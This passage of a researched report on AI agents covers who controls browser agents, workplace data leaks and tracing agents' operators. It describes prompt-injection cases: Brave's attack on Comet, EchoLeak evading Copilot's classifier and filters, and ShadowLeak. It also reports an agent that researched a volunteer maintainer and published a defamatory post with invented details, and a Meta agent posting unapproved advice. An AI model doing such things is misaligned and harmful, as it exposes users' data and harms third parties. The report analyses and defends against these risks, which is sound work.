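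Educated Guesswork makes a broader argument about who controls a browser, starting from the fact that people already use browsers to block ads, translate pages and read text aloud, whether or not a site approves. Someone who installs Comet has likewise chosen its way of shopping over Amazon's. If a shop's terms can dictate its visitors' software, the blog argues, another site could forbid ad blockers and sue a company whose browser includes one.

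Amazon also has money at stake. It earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, PPC Land notes, partly by selling prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, Rufus and Buy For Me. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with these tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). The ACLU supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

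The commercial motive is plausible, but it does not show that Amazon's other reasons are false. The claim that an agent inherits its user's permissions also leaves out Perplexity's own role. Permission for a customer to look at her order history does not imply permission for a company that has no agreement with Amazon to receive pictures of it.

### The case for the host's control

Amazon maintains that an agent must identify itself and that Amazon may then decide whether to admit it. Its strongest reason is prompt injection. Educated Guesswork describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet. A user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page where an attacker had planted instructions. Comet followed them, and the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from her Gmail. On Amazon, a dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product photo.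 These would be hard for the browser to filter out, because the agent has to read the page to shop. A hijacked agent might buy goods for the attacker or post fake reviews, and to Amazon this would look like the customer's own activity.

The size of this risk is unclear. Educated Guesswork considers it no worse than an ordinary security flaw in a browser, although it could matter more if such attacks became easy to carry out. Smith called Amazon's evidence limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks.

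Amazon also complained that the Assistant might miss the best price or fail to offer to add an item to an existing delivery. The court gave this little weight, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Another complaint is that Amazon has to filter out views by agents before it bills advertisers, who pay for views by humans. This is a real burden, but most of the filtering would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves.

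Amazon bases its claim to exclude agents altogether on a different idea, that it grants access to accounts on its own conditions. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes clauses that forbid "robots" and any use of account information for a third party's benefit. In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and best placed to do so. Amazon's spokesperson has compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app offers a restaurant's meals to the public, whereas Comet helps one customer use an account she already has.

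Amazon has applied the policy to much larger companies. Modern Retail (2025) reported that by November 2025 Amazon had told the agent that fetches live web pages for ChatGPT not to access its site. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions the customers had accepted. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself, but Amazon still detected it.

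### Possible compromises

Amazon's security concerns justify asking agents to identify themselves, but they are not enough to justify turning away every agent that does. A distinct user-agent string would have let Amazon block the Assistant easily, which gave Perplexity a reason not to send one.

One compromise would require agents to identify themselves and allow hosts to refuse them only for stated reasons, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Hosts could then monitor agents for signs of hijacking and exclude them from advertising counts. Users could keep their chosen agent, but Amazon would learn which purchases they delegate and might show the agent different offers. A small agent maker could easily add a plain-text declaration, but these are easy to forge, so a reliable scheme would need cryptographic signatures. The greater danger for a start-up is that a host may use a pretext to refuse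 an agent it doesn't recognize. Somebody would have to judge whether the stated reason was genuine, and a start-up may not survive a long dispute.

Hosts could instead provide an application programming interface (API), a channel designed for software, with published terms. A customer could then give her agent a narrow credential, such as one that allows purchases under $50 but does not reveal past orders. Comet's Assistant, by contrast, works in a session that has access to the whole account. The host could also limit each agent's traffic and cut off one that misbehaved without affecting the others. Agent makers would no longer have to rework their software whenever a page changed or the host added a new block.

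How useful this would be depends on the terms. Amazon already has an API for affiliates, websites that send it customers. Educated Guesswork reports that the API's terms forbid apps that emulate Amazon's own shopping app, and that there is no known alternative storefront for buying from Amazon. If the host alone sets the terms, users get the agents the host prefers, and small agent makers depend on a company that may compete with them.

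Legislators could limit that power by requiring the largest shops to admit agents. Existing US competition law probably would not require this, because courts usually let even a dominant company choose whom it deals with. Article 6(9) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) requires designated platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give users and any third party they authorise free, continuous access to the users' data. An agent could use this right to read a customer's order history, but the article does not oblige Amazon to accept an order from the agent.

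European banking law offers a fuller model. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank had to accept payment instructions that a licensed company sent with the customer's consent. The company had to identify itself to the bank and could use the customer's data only to provide that service. The bank could refuse access if it had evidence of fraud or unauthorised use.

A similar rule for shopping would let users bring their own agent to a dominant shop, and the shop would know whom it was admitting and which regulator to complain to. Start-ups would not need Amazon's permission, but they would need a licence, which large companies can afford more easily. Smaller retailers could still refuse agents if the duty applied only to dominant shops. The limit on data use would also cover what an agent's maker may do with the account pages it receives, which the CFAA ruling did not address.

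## Workplace assistants and confidential data: the Copilot flaw and Meta's internal leak

Amazon wanted to keep outside agents away from its customers' accounts, but employers usually connect workplace assistants to their staff's mail, files and calendars, because the assistants would be of little use otherwise. Confidential data can then reach the wrong people in more than one way. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak, that could have let an outsider steal data by emailing an employee. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's advice and exposed company and user data to colleagues who had no right to see it.

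### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, documents and chats. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains that Copilot could read any mail or file its user could open. The attacker in the study has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may find that email when it searches for an answer.

Researchers at the firm Aim Security, who discovered the flaw, put a prompt injection in such an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it gathered data from beyond that email and put it into a web request that the researchers could observe. The employee had to use Copilot at some point, but did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections, its filter for links to outside sites, and its limits on where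 Copilot's window could load content from.

The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the one-sentence official description, reproduced in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an unauthorised attacker could "disclose information over a network". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on an attack that needs no password and no action by the victim.

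Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had repaired the flaw by then and that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, and the only known disclosures took place in controlled research.

The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence that nobody used the flaw than it would be for software on a company's own machines. Microsoft's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* classes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning that it runs on the vendor's servers. Microsoft could therefore repair it for every customer at once, but customers depended on Microsoft to tell them whether anyone had used the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak,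 on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. An email with hidden text led the research agent to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's site. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's systems, the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in the browser or on its own computers.

Another flaw in Copilot came to light after the repair. Microsoft recorded it in May 2026 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but "information disclosure" is a broad category that includes faults unrelated to prompt injection.

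### The leak at Meta

The Meta incident involved only the company's own agent and employees. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, an internal agent reportedly posted inaccurate technical advice on a company forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which made sensitive company and user data accessible to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, says Meta confirmed that the agent gave faulty guidance, that an engineer exposed the data to staff as a result, and that the company raised a "Sev-1" alert, one of its highest grades.

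The public accounts do not establish what kinds of user data were involved, how many people the data concerned or whether any employee looked at it. Meta told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data. Meta's statement may well be true, since data can be open to thousands of people who never look for it, but only Meta has the access logs that would confirm this.

Accounts of the agent's role also vary. The OECD entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) calls the agent "rogue", but an AI wrote that summary. Knowles describes a routine query to an internal agent. If the forum account is right, the agent exceeded its delegated authority in one respect, by publishing an answer nobody had approved. The engineer then took the step that exposed the data. As far as anyone outside Meta can tell, the agent did not need access to the data.

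### How an assistant widens access

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, uses arranging a business trip as one example in its February 2026 guidance on agents. It advises employers to first imagine an office assistant or a travel agency doing the work. The same questions arise about which data the job requires and who receives them, and the answers should be the same for an agent as for a person. This is a useful starting point for the Denver trip, where the agent opened a message about a colleague's medical leave. A human assistant might have opened it too, but an assistant like Copilot differs from a human one in several ways that matter for confidentiality.

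An AI agent can use permissions on a larger scale than a person does. When it works in an employee's account, it can normally open everything she can, which is often far more than her job requires. If someone in finance saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can read, it may stay private for years because nobody knows where to look. An assistant that searches every readable file may find it the first time an employee asks what someone in her position should earn. The spreadsheet would then be exposed without a break-in or any change to the access settings.

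An agent can also combine sources that an organisation keeps apart. A personnel department separates sickness records from project plans partly so that managers do not pass over people who have been ill. An assistant with access to a team's calendars and messages could infer an illness from a cancelled meeting, a mention of a clinic and a changed rota, without opening a sickness record. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists such unintended inferences among the new risks of agents.

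Memory adds to this problem. The AEPD contrasts an agent that stores everything in one repository with one whose memory is separated by task, case and user. With a single repository, a password an employee supplied for one purpose may be available when a different task calls for one. The AEPD also warns that staff can now build agents with simple tools, without involving anyone responsible for security or data protection. The employer may then not know that the memory exists.

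Finally, an agent reads text from strangers, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should act on from text it should only read. The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as parts of the same input. Developers train models to give the user's request priority, which makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions but does not rule it out.

In June 2025, Simon Willison, whose definition of an agent appeared earlier, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out. EchoLeak depended on all three. If Copilot had lacked access to private data, a malicious email could still have misled it, but the attacker would have gained nothing confidential. If it had read only documents written by trusted staff, the outsider could not have reached it. If nothing could leave the company, Copilot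 might have given its user a strange answer, but the attacker would not have received the data.

Removing one of these elements is hard because ordinary office work requires them together. To answer a client's question about a contract, an agent has to read the client's email, look up the contract and send a reply. Ways for data to leave the company are also easy to overlook. The AEPD points out that every call to an outside tool sends out data, possibly including personal data, without the user or the employer necessarily seeing it. An employer that stops its agent from sending email may forget that the agent can still send data out through web searches.

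The law firm Freshfields notes that the Spanish guidance includes a "rule of 2" among its safeguards. Meta had published a similarly named rule in October 2025. Under Meta's version, an agent without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Copilot's design would have broken this rule. The rule is less useful for preventing what happened at Meta five months later, when a colleague trusted an agent's bad advice.

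### Who owes which duty

The main European law on such data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has its own version. It covers information about identifiable people, so it protects a colleague's medical leave but not a secret recipe. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. When an employer gives its staff an assistant, the roles usually look like this:

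| Party | Usual role | Main duties | What could change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Controller | Set the purposes, limit what the assistant reads, choose reliable suppliers, report breaches | Little, as long as it decides what the assistant is for |
| Assistant's vendor | Processor | Follow the employer's instructions, secure the service, tell the employer about breaches | Using the data for its own purposes makes it a controller |
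| Model's developer | Processor working for the vendor | The same duties, passed down by contract | Training on the data for itself makes it a controller; if the model runs only on the vendor's servers, it may receive no data at all |

Meta was the employer, the operator and the holder of the user data, so there was little room to dispute which organisation was accountable. With Copilot, the employer and Microsoft were separate organisations. When an agent consults a database that another organisation runs for its own purposes, that organisation may also be a controller, according to a summary of the Spanish guidance by Linklaters, another law firm.

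European regulators hold that the organisations involved remain responsible for an agent's actions, even when it acts autonomously. Under the AEPD's guidance, what an agent does with data remains legally attributable to the controller or processor that deploys it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Richard Nevinson of the ICO made the same point in October 2026, calling autonomy "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's November report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), applies this principle to companies that let agents run their campaigns.

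The employer may carry a responsibility that it is poorly placed to fulfil. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the consultant Heaton (2026) tells British businesses that the responsibility is mostly theirs, not the toolmaker's. But no Copilot customer could have found and repaired EchoLeak. The GDPR deals with this partly by giving processors their own duty to keep data secure. According to another post on Inside Privacy, the ICO also suggested in a January 2026 report that suppliers may have to build in strong controls before an agent reaches customers, because leaving governance to end users will not always work. The advertising report adds that organisations need evidence of how a supplier's system handles data and should not rely on contractual assurances alone.

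*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The colleague told her team about her medical leave so that they could plan around it, and arranging somebody else's trip is a different purpose. An employer might try to avoid this problem by defining the assistant's purpose as "helping staff with their work", which would cover almost anything. The ICO's January report advises against such broad statements and recommends setting a purpose for each stage of the processing. For the trip, the stages would include finding the client's new date and changing the bookings. Neither requires health data, for which the GDPR also sets stricter conditions.

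*Data minimisation* limits the data to what the purpose requires. This legal requirement conflicts with how people build assistants, because a developer who cannot predict the next request will be tempted to connect everything. The ICO warns against processing personal information just because it might be useful one day, and recommends letting users choose which tools and databases an agent can reach. In the Denver case, the agent needed the client's recent messages and the employee's calendar, but not the rest of the mailbox.

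The duty of *security* requires measures appropriate to the risk, but not that they prevent every attack. EchoLeak alone does not prove that Microsoft or its customers broke the law, because Copilot had several defences and Microsoft repaired the flaw. After June 2025, however, an employer could hardly call this kind of attack unforeseeable. An employer that now connects a home-made agent to its whole mail system, without limiting what the agent can send out, would have trouble defending that decision.

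*Breach notice* applies when a security failure leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must inform the people affected if the risk to them is high. A flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger these duties, so EchoLeak probably required no notices. If someone had exploited it, the 72 hours would have begun only when the employer learned of the theft, quite possibly from Microsoft.

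Meta's case is closer to a reportable breach. Unauthorised access by a company's own staff counts as a breach, even if the data never leave the company. If the exposed data included those of European users, Meta had to record the incident, and also had to report it unless harm was unlikely. That exception might apply if there was no sign that anyone had looked at the data during the two hours of exposure, but it would not apply if engineers had copied private messages. Meta has not said publicly whether it notified a regulator.

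The ICO is still working out how these duties apply to agents. Its January report was explicitly not guidance, and the call for evidence it opened on 8 October 2026 is not binding either. The ICO will use the answers in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it can take into account when enforcing the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Among its 30 requests, the ICO asks what developers should tell businesses that deploy their agents so that they can settle who is controller and who is processor (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). It also asks whether uncertainty about the law has delayed or stopped any deployments.

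### Limiting what the agent can do

Vendors would prefer to make models that ignore malicious instructions, because customers would then not have to give anything up. They have made progress, but some attacks still succeed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on a version of Claude that controls a web browser succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. By November, the rate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 1 per cent in a different browser test, which Anthropic still considered a meaningful risk. If the same rate applied to office email, an attacker who wrote to 1,000 employees would succeed with about ten.

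Such figures also depend on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. A filter that stops every known malicious email may therefore do little against an attacker who can study it and try again.

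Narrow permissions, by contrast, limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that takes this approach. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text, but cannot call any tools. The surrounding software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before every action. If an email contains an order to forward a contract to a stranger, the order may fool the second model, but that model cannot send anything. If it passes on the stranger's address in place of the client's, the rules can still block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

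On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, against 84 per cent for an agent without it. That is a modest loss for a much stronger guarantee. But somebody has to write the rules, which can block legitimate work if they are too strict or let data out if they are too loose. CaMeL also has trouble when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, for example to do whatever her manager requests in an email. It would not have prevented Meta's leak, in which nobody planted any instructions.

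If each agent has its own account and credential, the employer can more easily give it less access than the employee has, and an administrator can shut it off without locking the employee out. Logs then show whether the employee or the agent opened a file, which most of the records in the Denver example do not. In its call for evidence, the ICO asks about logs of this kind that record the agent's identity beside each action and are protected against tampering.

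Separate accounts can make things worse if several people share one agent. An agent that serves both the sales team and the personnel department may need access to both sets of files, and a salesperson could then use it to obtain records that she cannot open herself. To prevent this, the system has to check on every request that both the agent and the person asking are allowed to see the file. That takes more work than creating an account, and it depends on the employer's existing permissions being right, which those on the salary spreadsheet never were.

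The logs need protection too. The AEPD regards them as a safeguard because they let an employer trace what an agent did, but warns that they can turn into excessive surveillance of staff. If several agents use the same model, its logs may combine personal data from unrelated tasks. Meta had a similar but separate problem with a programme that tracked activity on employees' work laptops. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that records in 45,000 data tables, including private conversations and the full text of prompts, had been accessible within the company. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed them.

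Human approval is the most familiar safeguard and the one most easily weakened by repetition. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. Many were no doubt harmless, but someone who has approved dozens of requests in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely. Anthropic had found a partial solution in October 2025. Confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could work freely, cut the number of requests in the company's internal use by 84 per cent.

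An agent that asked for approval only before consequential steps would burden its user even less. Based on Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent that asked only before irreversible ones would interrupt its user about once in 125 calls. But with confidential data it is hard to tell which steps are consequential, because opening a file may expose a secret even though it changes nothing. The ICO's January report suggests requiring approval before an agent accesses personal information, but almost every work email contains some. An employer could require approval only for opening particular folders, such as medical and disciplinary records, and for sending any message outside the company.

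Even then, the person who approves a step has to be able to judge it. At Meta, an engineer could have questioned the agent's advice before acting on it, but carried it out anyway. The AEPD describes an "illusion of reliability", in which an agent appears consistent and effective although nobody has solid evidence that its results are right. If the system had asked for approval, the same engineer could simply have approved the change. A second engineer, required to check any change that opened user data to more staff, might have noticed the mistake whether the advice came from an agent or a colleague, though the check would have added some delay.

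## An agent with an unknown owner: the Matplotlib dispute and proposals to identify agents

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Shambaugh had nobody to write to, whereas Jake Moffatt knew that the chatbot in his case belonged to Air Canada, and Amazon's lawyers knew where to send their letter about Comet. The agent's operator came forward six days after the attack, but anonymously, and most of the public evidence comes from Shambaugh's own blog.

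### A refused contribution

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a maintainer accepts or closes it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project required that a human be able to show they understood any new code.

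MJ Rathbun's pull request responded to a task labelled "Good first issue" and offered a small gain in speed. Willison (2026) noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the account's profile, which suggested that it ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request. He later explained that he had written up the task to help new programmers join the project, and that doing so had taken longer than making the change would have. The maintainers eventually judged the gain too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

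The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the closed request. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

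Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. He does not report losing a job or income. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh says that, unlike with the agent's falsehoods, readers knew whom to blame for the quotations, and Ars Technica had a reputation to protect.

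### The operator's account

Shambaugh published the operator's statement, which described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported complaints about it, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". (One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing.)

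OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". An OpenClaw agent can edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so it is impossible to tell from the file whether a human wrote them.

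Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. The account's GitHub activity, which he plotted with a reader's help, shows that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which makes a human impostor unlikely. The operator could still have given an instruction during those eight hours, and Shambaugh's evidence on that point is weaker. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, and the operator had little reason to expect the post to attract attention. But the operator was unverifiable, waited six days to come forward and may have enjoyed the publicity.

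His estimate is reasonable, but only the operator's messages to the agent could confirm it, and those may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still describes the publication as alleged.

Even if the operator's version is true, a human had decided to let the agent publish without review and had answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". This gave the agent very broad authority. Apart from the line about not being an "asshole", it is hard to find a limit that the attack exceeded.

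### Remedies without a name

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public reply so that anyone who searched for his name would also find his version. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, but both requests depended on their goodwill. The account then became inactive. No single model developer could have stopped the agent. A company might have cut off access to its own model, but the operator could have switched to another, including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

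A defamation suit was possible in principle. US courts allow a claimant to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand account records from the website. GitHub's terms require a human to set up each automated account, supply a valid email address and accept responsibility for what the account does. GitHub therefore probably had an email address and some internet addresses to hand over. But an email address may not identify its owner, and tracing an internet address usually requires a second demand to the internet provider. A suit against GitHub would probably fail, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

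The claim against the operator would also be uncertain. Calling someone insecure is an opinion, which US law protects, so Shambaugh would have to rely on the post's invented facts. As a private person, he would normally need to prove at least negligence. The operator would say they never saw the post, and Shambaugh would answer that letting an agent publish unread posts about real people is careless. His blog mentions no lawsuit. He found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

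Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the account at that moment, but it would not reveal their name or show who had controlled it when the attack appeared.

### Evidence for attribution

To attribute an agent's act to someone, an investigator needs an identifier that distinguishes the running agent from others using the same model, and a link from that identifier to a person or company that can answer for it. The investigator also needs a record of what that person allowed and logs of what the agent did. In the Denver trip, different records would answer questions about the cancelled hotel room and the message about a colleague's medical leave:

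| Question | Record that would answer it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent cancelled the room? | An identifier that the hotel stores with the cancellation | Who was behind the agent |
| Who must answer for it? | A link from the identifier to the employee and her employer | Whether either of them permitted the cancellation |
| Could it cancel a non-refundable booking? | The employee's instruction and the limits she or her employer set | What she wanted, if the limits did not mention cancellations |
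| Did it open the message about medical leave? | The mail system's log, with the agent's identifier on each entry | Whether the contents went anywhere else |
| Why did it choose that reservation? | The employer's log of text sent to and from the model | Whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones |

Logs are useful as evidence only if other people have reason to trust them. An agent's own account is weak evidence, since MJ Rathbun, for example, wrote at one point that it had deployed itself. An operator's logs are better, but an operator with something to hide can edit them. One safeguard is to include in each entry a hash of the one before, so that a later change leaves a mismatch. The operator could still delete the whole log or omit an entry from the start. Shambaugh's timeline was persuasive because GitHub, which had no obvious stake in the dispute, had recorded the activity.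 For the same reason, the hotel's log would be better evidence of the cancellation than the employer's.

Even agents with a well-known operator can be hard to trace. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 but were not identified right away.

### Identifiers for running agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets people look up the maintenance history of one particular Boeing 747. The ID would consist of a code for the system and a unique code for the instance. It could also link to documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance started or that started it.

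Existing labels don't identify an individual agent across services. An access token identifies a user or device to one service, so a second service cannot use it to recognise the same agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a fingerprint of the model's files, so the fingerprint cannot distinguish them.

A digital signature can show who issued an ID and that nobody has altered it. The issuer must also tie the ID to the agent's own messages, or someone could copy a genuine ID onto another agent. If someone still manages to copy an ID, an innocent user may be accused and lack the expertise to show what went wrong. The 2024 paper therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

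The paper's example of agents that start other agents is a telephone scam. A user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different companies, and each one calls victims. If every sub-agent's ID points back to the first agent, the police can follow the links to the user. But the user could break the link by choosing a company that does not issue IDs, or by copying the instructions by hand into a new session. The telephone company could respond by refusing to connect agents without an ID.

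People who run open-weight models privately have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service, similar to the one that issues security certificates to websites. Hosts would have to require IDs for this to work, since an operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to request one. With MJ Rathbun, each model company's ID would have covered only part of the agent's activity. GitHub was in a better position to issue an ID, because the agent submitted its code, comments and blog posts through GitHub. But Shambaugh would have learned little more from an ID that wasn't linked to the operator's name than he did from the account name.

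To identify an agent's owner, somebody has to check a person's or company's legal identity and link it to the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to the registry behind a car's number plate. They also propose certificates for an agent's properties, such as how it handles sensitive data, but warn that the certifier may not check them properly. For example, the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

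### Proof of what the user permitted

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a record of the user's permission. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people use one account to log in to other websites. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. One token then identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can include limits and an expiry date. A hotel or airline checks these tokens before it gives the agent access.

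In the Denver case, the delegation token might have allowed the agent to change dates but not to cancel non-refundable bookings. The hotel's system could then have rejected the cancellation. This would work only if the hotel's software could read the limit and enforced it, and South and colleagues acknowledge that relying on outsiders in this way is a weakness.

They recommend setting limits on specific files, accounts and services, because ordinary software can enforce such limits. A phrase like "private emails" leaves too much to interpretation. A language model can turn a user's plain-English wishes into precise rules for her to review, but she may overlook a translation mistake, just as she may overlook a missing condition in a signed payment mandate.

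A thief who steals both the delegation token and the agent's secret key can pass as the agent until the token expires or someone revokes it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for organisations. Before each transaction, the system checks the organisation's current record of what each employee and agent may do, then issues a credential that works once. If the employer withdraws an agent's authority, the next transaction fails. The procedure does not protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent uses its own genuine credentials.

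Permission also has to hold when one agent passes it to another. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent states exactly what it understands the permission to cover, such as read-only access to two columns of a table, and the user or the first agent approves it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has, although a model may still set the limits and can set them badly. Revoking permission is complicated when two people share an agent, because one person's withdrawal should not cut off the other. A system called VERA keeps the agent's access open as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains.

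Someone who runs a model privately can also use delegation tokens, and an honest operator may want to, because hosts would be more willing to admit the agent. But the scheme accepts an ordinary email account as the user's identity. MJ Rathbun's operator could have registered the agent under a disposable address and signed a token that let it publish anything. Shambaugh would still not have known the operator's name, even though every check would have succeeded.

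### Current practice and the work at NIST

Few commercial agents come close to meeting these proposals. In the AI Agent Index, most agents had no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default, and only one signed its web requests. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so they may have missed undocumented practices, and the true figures may be somewhat better. The index describes products and doesn't show how a particular operator has configured one.

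The main official effort in the United States is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It would explore how computer systems can distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to a user, and record its actions together with the prompts and data behind them. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict its steps, and how to decide whether an employee may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The second problem also affects workplace assistants.

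The project starts with agents inside organisations, where the employer controls both the agent and many of the systems it enters, so it could help the employer in the Denver case. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first phase would not have helped Matplotlib's maintainers.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Kotz describes comments from two industry coalitions, which asked for durable logs that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did. Shambaugh had no such logs when he tried to work out who was behind the attack. NIST concluded from the comments that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers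 a separate consultation on agent security, found wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

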